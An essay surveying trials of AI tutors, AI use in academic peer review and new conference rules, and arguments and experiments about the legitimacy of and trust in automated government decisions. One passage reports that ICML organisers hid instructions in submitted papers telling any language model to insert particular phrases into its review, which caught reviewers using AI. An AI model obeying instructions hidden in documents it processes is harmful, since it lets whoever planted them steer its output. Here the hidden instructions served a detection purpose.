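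Access might have harmed students in some other way. Instructors may have set fewer online activities or answered fewer questions because they expected the assistant to help. But the researchers randomised only 30 instructors, who marked their own students, so a few strict markers among the 15 with the assistant could also have produced much of the gap. The trial shows more clearly that many students won't use a tutor just because it is available. Those who did use the assistant rarely treated it as a tutor. Nearly three quarters of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for comments on their own work. Instructors could have switched the assistant to a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had it on at the end of the term. Maryland is holding off on a wider release, according to *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than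 Answers* (Palmer, 2026).

Other trials have found benefits. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026), Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons in which pupils used its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. This was more than pupils there usually gain in a year, though the strongest pupils gained the most. Google makes the tutor, so an independent trial would be welcome. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring.

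The largest university trial let instructors design the AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 applied science and maths classes. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce their AI at once or wait a term. Some instructors built coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers, and others had students interview AI characters playing company managers. The researchers measured learning mainly with supervised exams and compared each class with its results from earlier years. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, although the margin of error runs from 0.06 to 0.59.

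Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. That is plausible, but these instructors also spent time rethinking their courses, with technical support and colleagues to swap ideas with. That effort might have produced some of the improvement even if they had made new worksheets instead. A fairer comparison would give the control group the same time and support to improve their courses without AI.

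Keeping an AI tutor from giving away answers may not be enough to help students learn much more. In *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low tested Khan Academy's maths exercises with an AI tutor set up to coach. Students seldom used the tutor, and their small gains were similar to those from the exercises alone. In most of the successful trials, a teacher in the room or an instructor who had built the AI for the course planned how students would use it.

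None of these trials followed students into a profession. Better exam results over one term are limited evidence against never-skilling, because lawyers and engineers take years to become experts, and much of that time comes after graduation.

### Reviewers who use AI

Academics judge each other's work through peer review, in which specialists read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Reviewing can be tedious and is usually unpaid, so reviewers are strongly tempted to hand the work to a language model.

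Researchers can estimate how many reviewers do this without identifying any of them. They compare how often certain words appear in human and AI-written reviews, then work out which mixture of the two best matches the reviews a conference received. Liang and colleagues used this method on four AI conferences in 2024 and estimated that language models had written or heavily altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. In late 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, classified 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, as entirely AI-generated. If its detector wrongly flagged one human review in 100, the mistakes would account for at most 760 of about 16,000 flagged reviews. That would hardly affect the estimate for the whole conference, though the same error rate would be alarming in a student's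 disciplinary hearing.

The organisers of ICML, another AI conference, found a better way to catch individual reviewers using AI in 2026. They hid instructions in the papers for any language model to include particular phrases in its review. They caught about 500 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected nearly 500 papers that those reviewers had submitted. A reviewer is very unlikely to write a prescribed phrase by accident, so this evidence is much stronger than a score based on writing style.

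AI can also improve reviews that people write. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues had a language model comment on reviews that were vague, rude or based on a misreading of the paper. About 27% of the reviewers who got comments revised their reviews. The reviewers had already read the paper and formed a view, and they could ignore the comments.

Conferences are moving from banning AI use to requiring its disclosure. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) describes how a conference on fairness and accountability in computing dropped its ban on AI-generated text in papers. Authors may now use such text if they disclose it and take full responsibility, and reviewers have clearer limits on how they may use AI. At STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, reviewers may use language models with the authors' consent but remain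 responsible for their reviews.

### How theoretical computer scientists are adapting

A theorem used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, because proving one required that understanding. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the reasons for studying it. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the organisers guessed that it would get between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules.

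They limited each author to five submissions and required authors to post their papers publicly. They also ended anonymous submission, which STOC had adopted in 2023, so that authors would have to stand behind their work. Most unusually, an author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper, appearing on screen and delivering it personally, although AI may help with the slides.

The public list reached 1,665 papers in November, about twice the usual number. It might have been longer without the rules, but they evidently didn't hold submissions near their old level. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take nearly 700 hours to watch once, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Reviewers don't have to watch them, and the organisers expect them to mainly when they suspect the authors don't understand their own paper.

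Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, worried in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that author videos would hurt non-native English speakers and bring out reviewers' unconscious biases. The organisers reply that the paper is still what counts, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. Naming authors carries a similar risk. In a 2017 experiment at another computer science conference, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues found that reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous people and from top universities.

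Authors must also disclose any substantive use of AI. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, asks in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (2026) what anyone is supposed to do with the information. As he understands the rules, a disclosure won't count against a paper, so authors have no reason to lie, but reviewers have little reason to read the disclosure. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) expects that if a university used disclosures to decide whom to hire, people would write them carefully, and perhaps misleadingly.

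Hiring committees used to rely partly on the number of papers a candidate had written, which AI can now inflate, and on letters of recommendation, many of which now seem to be AI-generated. They need another way to find out what a candidate can do. Fortnow endorses a proposal by a group of theory professors that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. A department could test this with a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard and answers questions as they come up.

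A chalk talk can't show who found a proof, because a candidate could spend a month studying a theorem that AI had proved and then explain it very well. This may matter less than it seems if the department wants someone to teach students and judge other people's work, since the candidate would understand the proof. It matters more if the department wants someone who can tell which problems are worth working on, and three finished papers aren't much evidence of that.

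The cap on recent papers may favour people who built up a long list before July 2026 over those who are just starting. Judging understanding also takes professors' time, and they now have more papers to review. The 32 mathematicians at an October 2026 meeting accepted that such changes would temporarily put greater burdens on faculty, but thought the effort necessary to support students and younger colleagues, according to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

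FOCS, the other leading conference in the field, hasn't decided what to do. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026), open until 4 January 2027, asks researchers which of the conference's traditional goals, including selecting the best papers, should remain a priority.

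## When does an automated decision lack legitimate authority?

In 2020 the government told England's exam regulator to produce grades without exams, and the regulator published its method. It could still have lacked the right to lower a student's grade because earlier students at her school had done badly. Denying that right goes further than saying the grade was wrong, because a legitimate authority's decision can be binding even when it is mistaken. Authority would be of little use if people only had to accept the decisions they agreed with. If a court misjudges a boundary dispute, for example, the losing neighbour still has to move his fence unless he wins an appeal.

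Normative legitimacy is an institution's actual right to decide, and it includes a right to make some mistakes. To find out whether automation destroys this legitimacy, we need to know what gave the institution its right to decide.

### Why accept an official's decision?

Suppose a benefits agency refuses a woman's claim for disability benefit. The agency could defend its authority on five grounds. The legislature gave it the power to decide such claims (lawful delegation). Its staff know more about disability and work than most people do (competence). She had a chance to put her case to someone with no stake in the result (fair procedure). The agency gave her a reason she can dispute, such as that she can sit at a desk for four hours (contestable reasons). A named official has to defend the decision to a court or a minister (an answerable person). These grounds usually come together, so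 people seldom ask which matters most, but automation can remove one and leave the rest.

Max Weber thought people accept authority out of tradition, out of devotion to a remarkable leader, or because they believe that the rules are valid and that officials hold their posts under them. Modern agencies depend on the last of these. But Weber was describing beliefs about legitimacy, which can be mistaken. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that people are especially likely to misjudge the legitimacy of automated systems because these systems are often secret and look objective.

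The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished legitimacy that comes from participation from legitimacy that comes from results. A parliament relies mostly on participation, since voters chose its members, while an independent central bank relies mostly on results. Defenders of decision tools tend to talk about results and critics tend to talk about participation, so they can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a tool is legitimate.

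Theorists of the rule of law also set standards for the rules themselves. According to the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, rules should be general, public, clear and fairly stable, they shouldn't require the impossible, and officials should follow the rules they have announced. Software may follow rules more consistently than officials do, since it doesn't make exceptions for friends, but if nobody has published those rules, they fail Fuller's requirement that rules be public.

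Competence is the most disputed of the five grounds. Stone and Mittelstadt reject Raz's view that competence can give someone a claim to be obeyed. Even if you are a brilliant investor and your friend wastes her money, you have no right to run her finances. They argue that accuracy, fairness and expertise concern how someone should use power and for what ends, not who may hold it. They also doubt that consent can make such decisions legitimate, because a defendant can't take her case to a court that doesn't use a risk score. They are cautiously hopeful about democratic authorisation.

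Their example shows that competence can't create authority by itself, but authority that somebody else has granted can still depend on it. A surgeon's skill doesn't entitle her to operate on strangers, but a hospital that hired her for her skill should stop her operating if she loses it. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron make a similar argument about government agencies.

### What if agencies throw away their expertise?

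Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, start from an old puzzle in American law. The US Constitution gives "all legislative powers" to Congress, yet agencies write binding rules, enforce them and rule on disputes about them. Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. Because the Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, Congress needs a good reason to hand any of it over.
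2. The accepted reason is that the modern world is too complex and changes too fast for a few hundred legislators. An agency can build up expertise, respond to new conditions and treat unusual cases differently.
3. Courts defer to agencies for much the same reason.
4. Agencies increasingly hand decisions to software that their officials can't explain, correct or adapt.
5. An agency that does this no longer supplies the expertise and flexibility that justified its power.
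6. It therefore undermines its own claim to that power.

If officials only pass cases on to a software company's product, Calo and Citron ask, why shouldn't Congress hire the company itself?

Their evidence for the fourth step comes from lawsuits. In Arkansas, nurses used to visit disabled people, fill in a 286-question survey and decide how many hours of home care each person needed, up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm, which cut one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials and their contractors admitted that they had missed errors the claimants' lawyers found, and that they often lacked the expertise to find them.

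Calo and Citron acknowledge that the cases that reach court are probably among the worst. Most also involve state agencies, while the argument about Congress concerns federal ones. The third step has weakened since they wrote, because in 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. This weakens the overall argument only slightly, because it depends mainly on the second step. The first step does not apply in Britain, where Parliament can delegate power more or less as it likes. A critic there would have to argue that Parliament gave an agency its power on the understanding that experts would use it.

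The fifth step is the most open to question. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr have argued that machine learning is compatible with American rules on delegation. They say that whoever builds such a tool has to specify its goal, which satisfies the requirement that an "intelligible principle" guide any delegated power. Calo and Citron reply that this confuses the legal test with the reasons for having it. They seem right, but an agency can keep its expertise while software decides the cases. Its scientists are still using their expertise if they chose the tool, test it every month and know which kinds of claim it gets wrong. An agency gives up its expertise only when nobody there can tell whether the software is deciding well.

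Calo and Citron would probably accept this. They want agencies to adopt only tools that strengthen the case for having agencies. They don't want to abolish agencies or ban software, and they blame much of the trouble on legislatures that underfund agencies. Coglianese (2021) is more optimistic. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, he expects responsible automation to advance the values behind administrative law, though he worries that it could leave government without enough empathy.

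The argument also supports a narrower conclusion than the phrase "crisis of legitimacy" in the paper's subtitle suggests. An agency that can't explain how it sets home-care hours has a weak claim to set them, but it may still know a great deal about foster care.

### Two chances to object

Citron had made a different argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Under American administrative law, an agency usually has to publish a draft of a general rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it. Before it takes something away from a particular person, it has to tell her and hear her side. Citron explains that each procedure makes up for the limits of the other. Commenting on the draft lets people object to the whole policy, which a claimant usually can't do at her hearing. The hearing lets her describe circumstances that commenters may not have foreseen. Both procedures depend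 on the agency giving clear reasons.

Software can take away both the public's chance to comment on a rule and a person's chance to contest how it was applied. Citron argues that programmers inevitably alter a rule when they turn it into code, in ways that the public and the courts can't review. One benefits system in Colorado applied more than 900 rules that had never gone through public comment. Some were illegal, including one that denied food stamps to people with drug convictions. At a hearing, a claimant may not know which rule the computer applied, and the hearing officer may assume the computer is right.

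Citron also found a flaw in how American courts decide what procedure a person is owed. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, courts weigh what the person stands to lose, and how many mistakes an extra safeguard would prevent, against what the safeguard would cost. Suppose a fault in a program's code has deprived 10,000 people of $2,000 each in benefits, and it would cost $500,000 to have experts examine the code. One examination could correct all their cases, which are worth $20 million in total, but a court that considers only one person's $2,000 loss will refuse it.

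This argument applies regardless of anyone's expertise, since even a programmer who could improve the statute would have no authority to change it. The argument also doesn't require a human to decide every case. An agency could address much of it by publishing the rules in its software, inviting comments on them and telling each claimant which rule it had applied.

### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) worries about software that works well, whereas Calo, Citron and most other critics point to software that works badly. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions.

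Danaher models his argument on one about rule by the wise. If good results are what make a decision legitimate, and some people are better than others at getting good results, it seems to follow that those people should rule. The philosopher David Estlund rejected this conclusion because a government owes its citizens reasons that they can understand and accept, and the wise may be unable to supply them. Danaher substitutes software for the wise:

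1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far they can do either.
3. That reliance is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free shelf. This saves space, but a worker can't find anything without the software's directions. He fears that public decisions could end up like this through a series of changes that each looked sensible at the time.

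Danaher thinks that when a tax office uses a tool to pick out likely evaders, people must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every detail. Just knowing what the tool does isn't enough. But he thinks results matter as well as procedure. He accepts that algorithms can produce better results and may sometimes treat minorities more fairly, so he calls algocracy a threat without claiming that every use of an algorithm is illegitimate.

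The first premise is too strong if it means that each citizen must understand each decision. Most taxpayers don't understand the tax code and rely on accountants, journalists, judges and opposition politicians who do. A more plausible premise is that somebody independent of the government must be able to understand how it decides. The philosopher Seth Lazar holds that, with rare exceptions, powerful people act legitimately only if they can explain their decisions to those they act for. In a democracy this includes the voters, who may want an explanation even when the person affected by a decision is content with it.

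*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) offers a more basic criticism of Danaher, arguing that opacity destroys legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. Nobody has a right to know why an algorithm places toasters next to dictionaries, but a claimant who can't find out why she lost her benefit can't use her right to appeal. The paper also questions whether the standards we apply to human rulers apply with the same force to algorithms. Even if they don't, they still apply to the agency that uses the algorithm.

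### An accurate tool that nobody can explain

A hypothetical case illustrates the disagreement. A benefits agency buys a neural network to decide disability claims, and the legislature has approved its use. Specialists check a sample of decisions and find that the network gets 4% wrong, compared with 9% for the agency's caseworkers. But nobody can explain why the network refused any particular claim.

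The network would make 500 fewer mistakes in 10,000 claims, and anyone who wants to forbid it has to justify the extra mistakes to the people affected. The agency also has good evidence that the network works, and people often accept expertise on the basis of such evidence. Doctors have prescribed drugs for decades without knowing how they work, because trials showed that the drugs were effective.

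However, a claimant can't opt out of a benefits decision the way a patient can refuse a drug. The law also sets conditions for the benefit, such as being unable to work, rather than awarding it to people who resemble past claimants. A refusal ought to identify the condition the claimant fails to meet. If the agency can't identify it, neither she nor a court can tell whether the network applied the legal conditions or relied on something that merely correlates with them, such as her postcode. This case supports the conclusion of *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for an agency's legitimacy.

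The agency could keep most of the benefit by letting the network approve claims and sending the rest to caseworkers, who would decide them afresh and give reasons. The caseworkers would bring back some of the errors. That seems an acceptable price for a decision that could leave someone without an income, but a smaller one might not be. If the tool only chose which tax returns to audit, its opacity would matter much less, because an auditor would still have to find something wrong with the return and say what it was. (Choosing people by nationality, as in the Dutch childcare scandal, would be wrong however good the audit.)

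### A clear rule, badly applied

A city allocates council flats by a published formula that anyone could work out by hand. Families qualify if their income after tax is below a certain limit. A programmer mistakenly uses income before tax, and the city refuses 300 eligible families.

Citron's argument fits this case exactly, because the software is applying a rule that the council never adopted. By Fuller's standard, officials are no longer acting on the rule they announced. Danaher's argument hardly applies, since people can understand the rule and the officials haven't lost any expertise.

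The city has to reconsider the 300 refusals, but it keeps its authority to allocate flats, just as it would if a clerk had made the same mistake 300 times. That changes if officials discover the mistake and carry on, as they did in Robodebt. They are then knowingly using a power the law didn't give them, and the right to make mistakes no longer protects them. Publishing the rule makes this less likely, because a refused family can compare it with their letter and see that the figure is wrong.

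### The official who signs everything

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI recommend rulings on disputed unemployment claims, cutting the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if she agreed. If she changed it, the department would investigate the discrepancy, which would tend to discourage changes.

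A referee who signed every ruling an automated tool drafted, spending five minutes on each, could issue 96 in an eight-hour day. Each ruling would meet the formal requirements, because she was legally appointed and the ruling gives reasons and bears her signature. But she couldn't defend those reasons if asked, and the claimant's arguments would never have reached anyone they might have persuaded.

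If the law says that a referee must decide, a referee who just adopts a tool's answer hasn't done so. English and Australian courts have long held that an official who simply acts on someone else's orders has failed to exercise the discretion that the law gave her. Nobody authorised the referee to hand her decision to a tool, even if she is right that it makes fewer mistakes than she does. A minister who signs a hundred letters without reading them is in a better position, since civil servants thought about what the letters should say, and he can ask them to explain.

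The legislature could fix part of this problem by changing the law so that the tool decides. That would at least be honest, and it would make clear that claimants need a real hearing somewhere else. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that a legislature can't do this for every decision. It says the chain of authority must end with a human when a decision involves fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences or moral judgement, because software can't bear responsibility.

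Software can't bear responsibility, but that doesn't mean a person has to decide each case. Dutch speed-camera fines are coercive, but parliament fixed the penalties and an agency has to defend them. The argument for requiring a person to decide each case is much stronger in sentencing, because no legislature can decide in advance what a particular offender deserves, which leaves only the judge to decide it.

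### Are human decisions any more legitimate?

All this may hold software to a standard that people don't meet. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers the main grounds for claiming a right to have a human decide one's case and finds that none supports a general right. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the right has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should find other ways to support human agency.

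Huq argues that other people's minds are as opaque as machine-learning tools. A judge's stated reasons may be after-the-fact rationalisations, like those of the bail judges who claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to follow the prosecutor. Some lawful decisions also come without reasons. The US Supreme Court usually gives none when it declines to hear a case, and juries don't explain their verdicts.

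A judge's stated reason can be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how she reached her decision. If she justifies an order by writing that the defendant missed three hearings, his lawyer can show that he missed only one, and an appeal court can consider whether three missed hearings justify the order. As the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued, giving a reason also commits the judge to treating similar cases the same way. A rationalisation can serve all these purposes. AI-written reasons could too, if an official had to stand by them and the decision changed when they turned out to be false. They serve none of these purposes if the decision would stand whatever the text said. An institution can sometimes do without reasons, but juries can do so only because a trial has many other safeguards, such as twelve jurors and evidence heard in public.

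Unaided officials are also inconsistent. Huq cites a study of American asylum cases in which facts relevant to the case explained only about a third of the outcomes. If a refugee's fate depends on which judge she gets, the court is failing to treat like cases alike, and its authority depends partly on doing so. A tool gives the same answer to the same file, which is a real argument for its authority, though it can also apply the wrong criteria to everyone.

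Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom a background-check program wrongly flagged when she applied for housing assistance. A conscientious official investigated and corrected the mistake. Huq points out that if everyone could appeal to such an official, people with bad claims would appeal too, and that reviewers can't reliably tell bad claims from good ones. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made predictions less accurate. Huq would put the effort into testing and improving the whole system, and suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to human review.

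This argument is persuasive for predictions, where a reviewer may only be able to offer another guess, but much less so for facts. An official can check whether a record belongs to the Catherine Taylor who is applying for housing. Testing the system will help future applicants, but it won't find her a home. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge decisions in addition to regulation of whole systems, and there is no reason to choose between the two.

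Huq also questions whether people find human decisions more dignified. A welfare claimant may prefer a form on a screen to an interview with a stranger who looks down on her. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object that arguments based on the failings of human decision-makers leave out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Huq partly agrees, since he would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component, including many trials. In 2020 he could say that machines were unable to handle moral questions. Language models now discuss them fluently, but making a good moral argument doesn't give anyone the authority to settle a case.

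More accurate decisions don't always have more legitimate authority. Under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes and went back to having people decide. They found far fewer, which left more defective pipes in the ground. If Flint's residents and elected officials understood that this would happen and still chose to drop the tool, they were entitled to make that decision, even though it was a poor one.

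Huq's view is compatible with Calo and Citron's. Huq asks what an individual can demand, and says in a footnote that he offers no full theory of the state's legitimacy. Even if a claimant has no right to a human decision-maker, the agency might still have no right to use a tool it can't test or explain.

### When authority is lost

The conditions below apply to a particular decision or programme, since an institution can lose its authority over one and keep it over others. Deciding a case without a human doesn't by itself remove that authority, because people may have made the rule and still answer for it. Public distrust doesn't remove it either, because people can distrust an agency that has every right to decide.

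For a decision that seriously affects someone, any one of these is enough to remove the institution's authority:

- The law doesn't give the institution this power, or it requires a particular official to decide and she only signed.
- Officials know that the software departs from the law and keep using it.
- The institution claims to be judging cases but has no good evidence that the tool can judge them.
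- Nobody can give a reason that connects the decision to the legal test, even on appeal, and no other safeguard makes up for this.
- The person affected can't get her objection considered by anyone with the power to change the decision.
- No official or legislator has to answer for the result.

These weaken an institution's authority without removing it:

- The tool's method is secret or too complex to follow, but the institution has tested it, and an official will decide a disputed case afresh and give reasons.
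- The software contains a mistake that nobody has noticed yet. The institution must correct the decisions it affected, but keeps the right to make new ones.
- Programmers settled a question that the law had left open, without consulting the public. If the law required consultation, they had no authority to settle it.
- The staff could no longer do the work unaided, but someone independent of the supplier can still check it. If the method is also secret, there may be nobody left who can, and the institution will soon have no good evidence that the tool works.
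- The tool makes mistakes, but fewer than the people it replaced, and those affected can have them corrected.

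## Do people trust institutions less when they automate decisions?

Claimants may not accept a benefits agency's decision even when the agency has every right to make it. Perceived legitimacy matters because courts and agencies depend on most people complying without being forced.

The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they feel the decision-maker heard them and treated them fairly. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and the courts, and about half of them again a year later. Their respect for legal authority depended more on how officials treated them than on whether they got what they wanted. Researchers call this effect procedural justice.

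Researchers measure perceived fairness by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "the procedure was fair" or "I had a chance to put my side", often on a scale from 1 to 7. Surveys can't easily show that these feelings change behaviour, because someone who already respects the courts may both see a hearing as fair and obey the result. Most experiments on automated decisions measure only ratings of fairness or trust.

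### Human and algorithmic judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had Americans read about a man who received an unfavorable decision: he was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. They randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. At the algorithm's hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. When the reasoning was easy to follow, it was presented as a flowchart that showed how much each factor counted.

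In the first experiment, with 1,710 people in 2020, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a 7-point scale. The second, with 5,086 people in 2021, used only the bail story, and the gap was 0.58 points, about a third of a standard deviation.

The story affected people's ratings more than whether the judge was a human or an algorithm. On average, people rated an algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence about 0.8 points fairer than a human who refused him a refund. They may have felt that John deserved the sentence because his robbery had killed a bank clerk. If so, their ratings of the procedure partly reflected what they thought of the result.

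A hearing and an understandable decision each added about 0.3 points, whether the judge was human or not. An algorithm that offered both therefore scored about the same as a human who offered neither, and the real alternative to an algorithm is sometimes a human procedure that poor. But when the human also offered both, the gap was about as wide as before. About a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had had a hearing, so the experiments may understate how much a hearing matters.

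Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred the human decision-maker. The belief that humans are more accurate accounted for about 29% of the preference, and the belief that they are more thorough for 27%. The feeling that the person being judged had a chance to speak accounted for only 2%. These estimates rest on strong assumptions, because the researchers didn't vary the beliefs. If the estimates are right, the preference should weaken as people come to see algorithms as accurate.

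### Adding a human

These experiments took place before ChatGPT, but the gap has persisted as AI has become more familiar. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two more experiments, again on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants in total. People still considered an algorithm less fair than a human judge. This time, some participants read about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and then made the final decision. That arrangement eliminated the gap, even when the human barely reviewed the recommendation.

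An earlier paper, *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023), studied policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and found that more human oversight could make automated decisions seem fairer. The 2026 experiments suggest that a court needs very little human oversight of its automated decisions to get this benefit. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

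### Giving reasons

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested the effect of giving people reasons for a decision, with 4,250 participants in Germany. They read about an asylum seeker who wants to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wants a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. Some participants saw only the decision. Others were also told that it followed "applicable regulations", or were shown the general criteria. The remaining two groups saw the criteria and were told either how they applied to this person or what would have had to be different to change the result.

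Overall, people again rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones. Giving reasons specific to the individual case raised fairness ratings more than giving general criteria did, and the increase was larger for automated decisions. This narrowed the gap and in some cases effectively closed it.

In the American experiments, an understandable decision had helped humans and algorithms about equally. The results may differ because a flowchart describes how a system works, while an individual reason explains why the mother's daughter didn't get a place. But Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves, and a real agency would need a system that could supply true ones.

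In 2023 Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen compared how trust is affected by explaining an algorithm's decision and by giving people access to the algorithm. Participants read about a refused visa or a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations raised trust more than access did, though the results differed between the two scenarios. *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) again found that explanations raised trust, but this time access mattered too, so FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Whether or not access raises trust, an agency has good reason to open its code to outsiders, because a lawyer or journalist may find an error that no claimant would notice.

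*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) suggests that trust may also rise when people see the government trying to explain a recommendation, whatever kind of explanation it gives. The German results show that the content of an explanation can matter too. But participants in such studies usually can't check an explanation, so a plausible false one might reassure them just as much as a true one.

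### When one failure damages trust in other systems

An agency's reputation can also suffer from mistakes it didn't make. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In the first, Americans read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose hours of home care had been cut without explanation. Half read that an algorithm had cut her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make the same kind of mistake in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Two similar studies on other benefits, one of them with people who worked or had trained in technology, also found differences of about a third of a standard deviation.

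Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as much more alike than people are. In one study, they told some participants that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. In another, they said that the second state's algorithm would only assist a person, who would make the final decision. Both changes made people less pessimistic about the second algorithm:

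| What changed | Another algorithm | Another person | Another algorithm, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants read that the algorithms differed | 5.28 | 4.39 | 4.64 |
| A person made the final decision | 5.39 | 4.60 | 4.30 |

*Average rating of how likely the second decision-maker was to make mistakes, from 1 to 7.*

The effect could keep people from claiming money they are entitled to. Parents who read that an algorithm had miscalculated family benefits were more reluctant to apply in their own state if it used an algorithm too. Their reluctance averaged 3.97 out of 7, compared with 2.93 for parents who read the same story about a person.

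The largest difference was in trust in a police department. Participants read that an algorithm or a person had failed to prevent child abuse in one place, then rated their trust in a department elsewhere that used the same kind of decision-maker. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 when the department used an algorithm and 4.02 when it used a person. But no group rated the second department without first reading about a failure, so people might distrust a police algorithm just as much if they had never heard of one going wrong. The study about different contractors is better evidence of spillover, because it changed only how similar the algorithms seemed.

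Longoni and colleagues suspect that people generalise too much, since agencies often build their own systems or buy them from different companies. But if two states license the same product, a fault in one state's system is good evidence about the other's. An algorithm's mistake can also affect every claim in a state, so it is reasonable to draw broader conclusions from it.

### People who expect humans to be biased

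Some people have reasons to prefer automated decisions. In a 2021 survey experiment, Susan Miller and Lael Keiser found that Black Americans were more favourable to automated traffic enforcement when the police force had few Black officers. A camera can't single out a driver because of his race, although officials still choose where to put it.

Race also affected views of judges. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an early summary of the 2026 experiments covering more than 4,800 observations, reports that Black participants considered algorithmic judges less fair than human ones, but the gap was significantly smaller than for white participants. In the published study, giving a human the final decision closed the gap completely for white and conservative participants, but only partly for Black liberals. A human reviewer may do little to reassure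 someone who expects the human to be biased. Still, Black participants didn't generally prefer the algorithm, so expecting judges to be biased evidently isn't enough to make people trust software.

Preferences also depend on the decision and on who is asked. In a 2020 study, students at a German university considered admission by algorithm fairer than admission by a committee. When Henning and Langenbach asked a broader sample of Germans about admission to a master's degree, respondents considered a committee fairer.

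Longoni and colleagues cite research showing that people are less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible than when a person is. If people expect software to be neutral, an agency that uses it could discriminate for longer before anyone protests.

### After a real scandal

Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell how much trust a failure destroys. In the Netherlands, the childcare benefits scandal brought down the government in 2021. According to Statistics Netherlands, the share of people who trusted the lower house of parliament fell from about half in 2020 to about a quarter in 2022.

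The scandal may have contributed to this, but so may other events. Trust had risen sharply in 2020, probably because people rallied behind their leaders early in the pandemic, even though the scandal was already in the news. Some of the later fall was a return to normal. Trust may also have fallen because the parties took a record time to form a government after the March 2021 election, and because energy prices soared in 2022. People who did lose trust because of the scandal may also have blamed politicians and officials more than the risk model.

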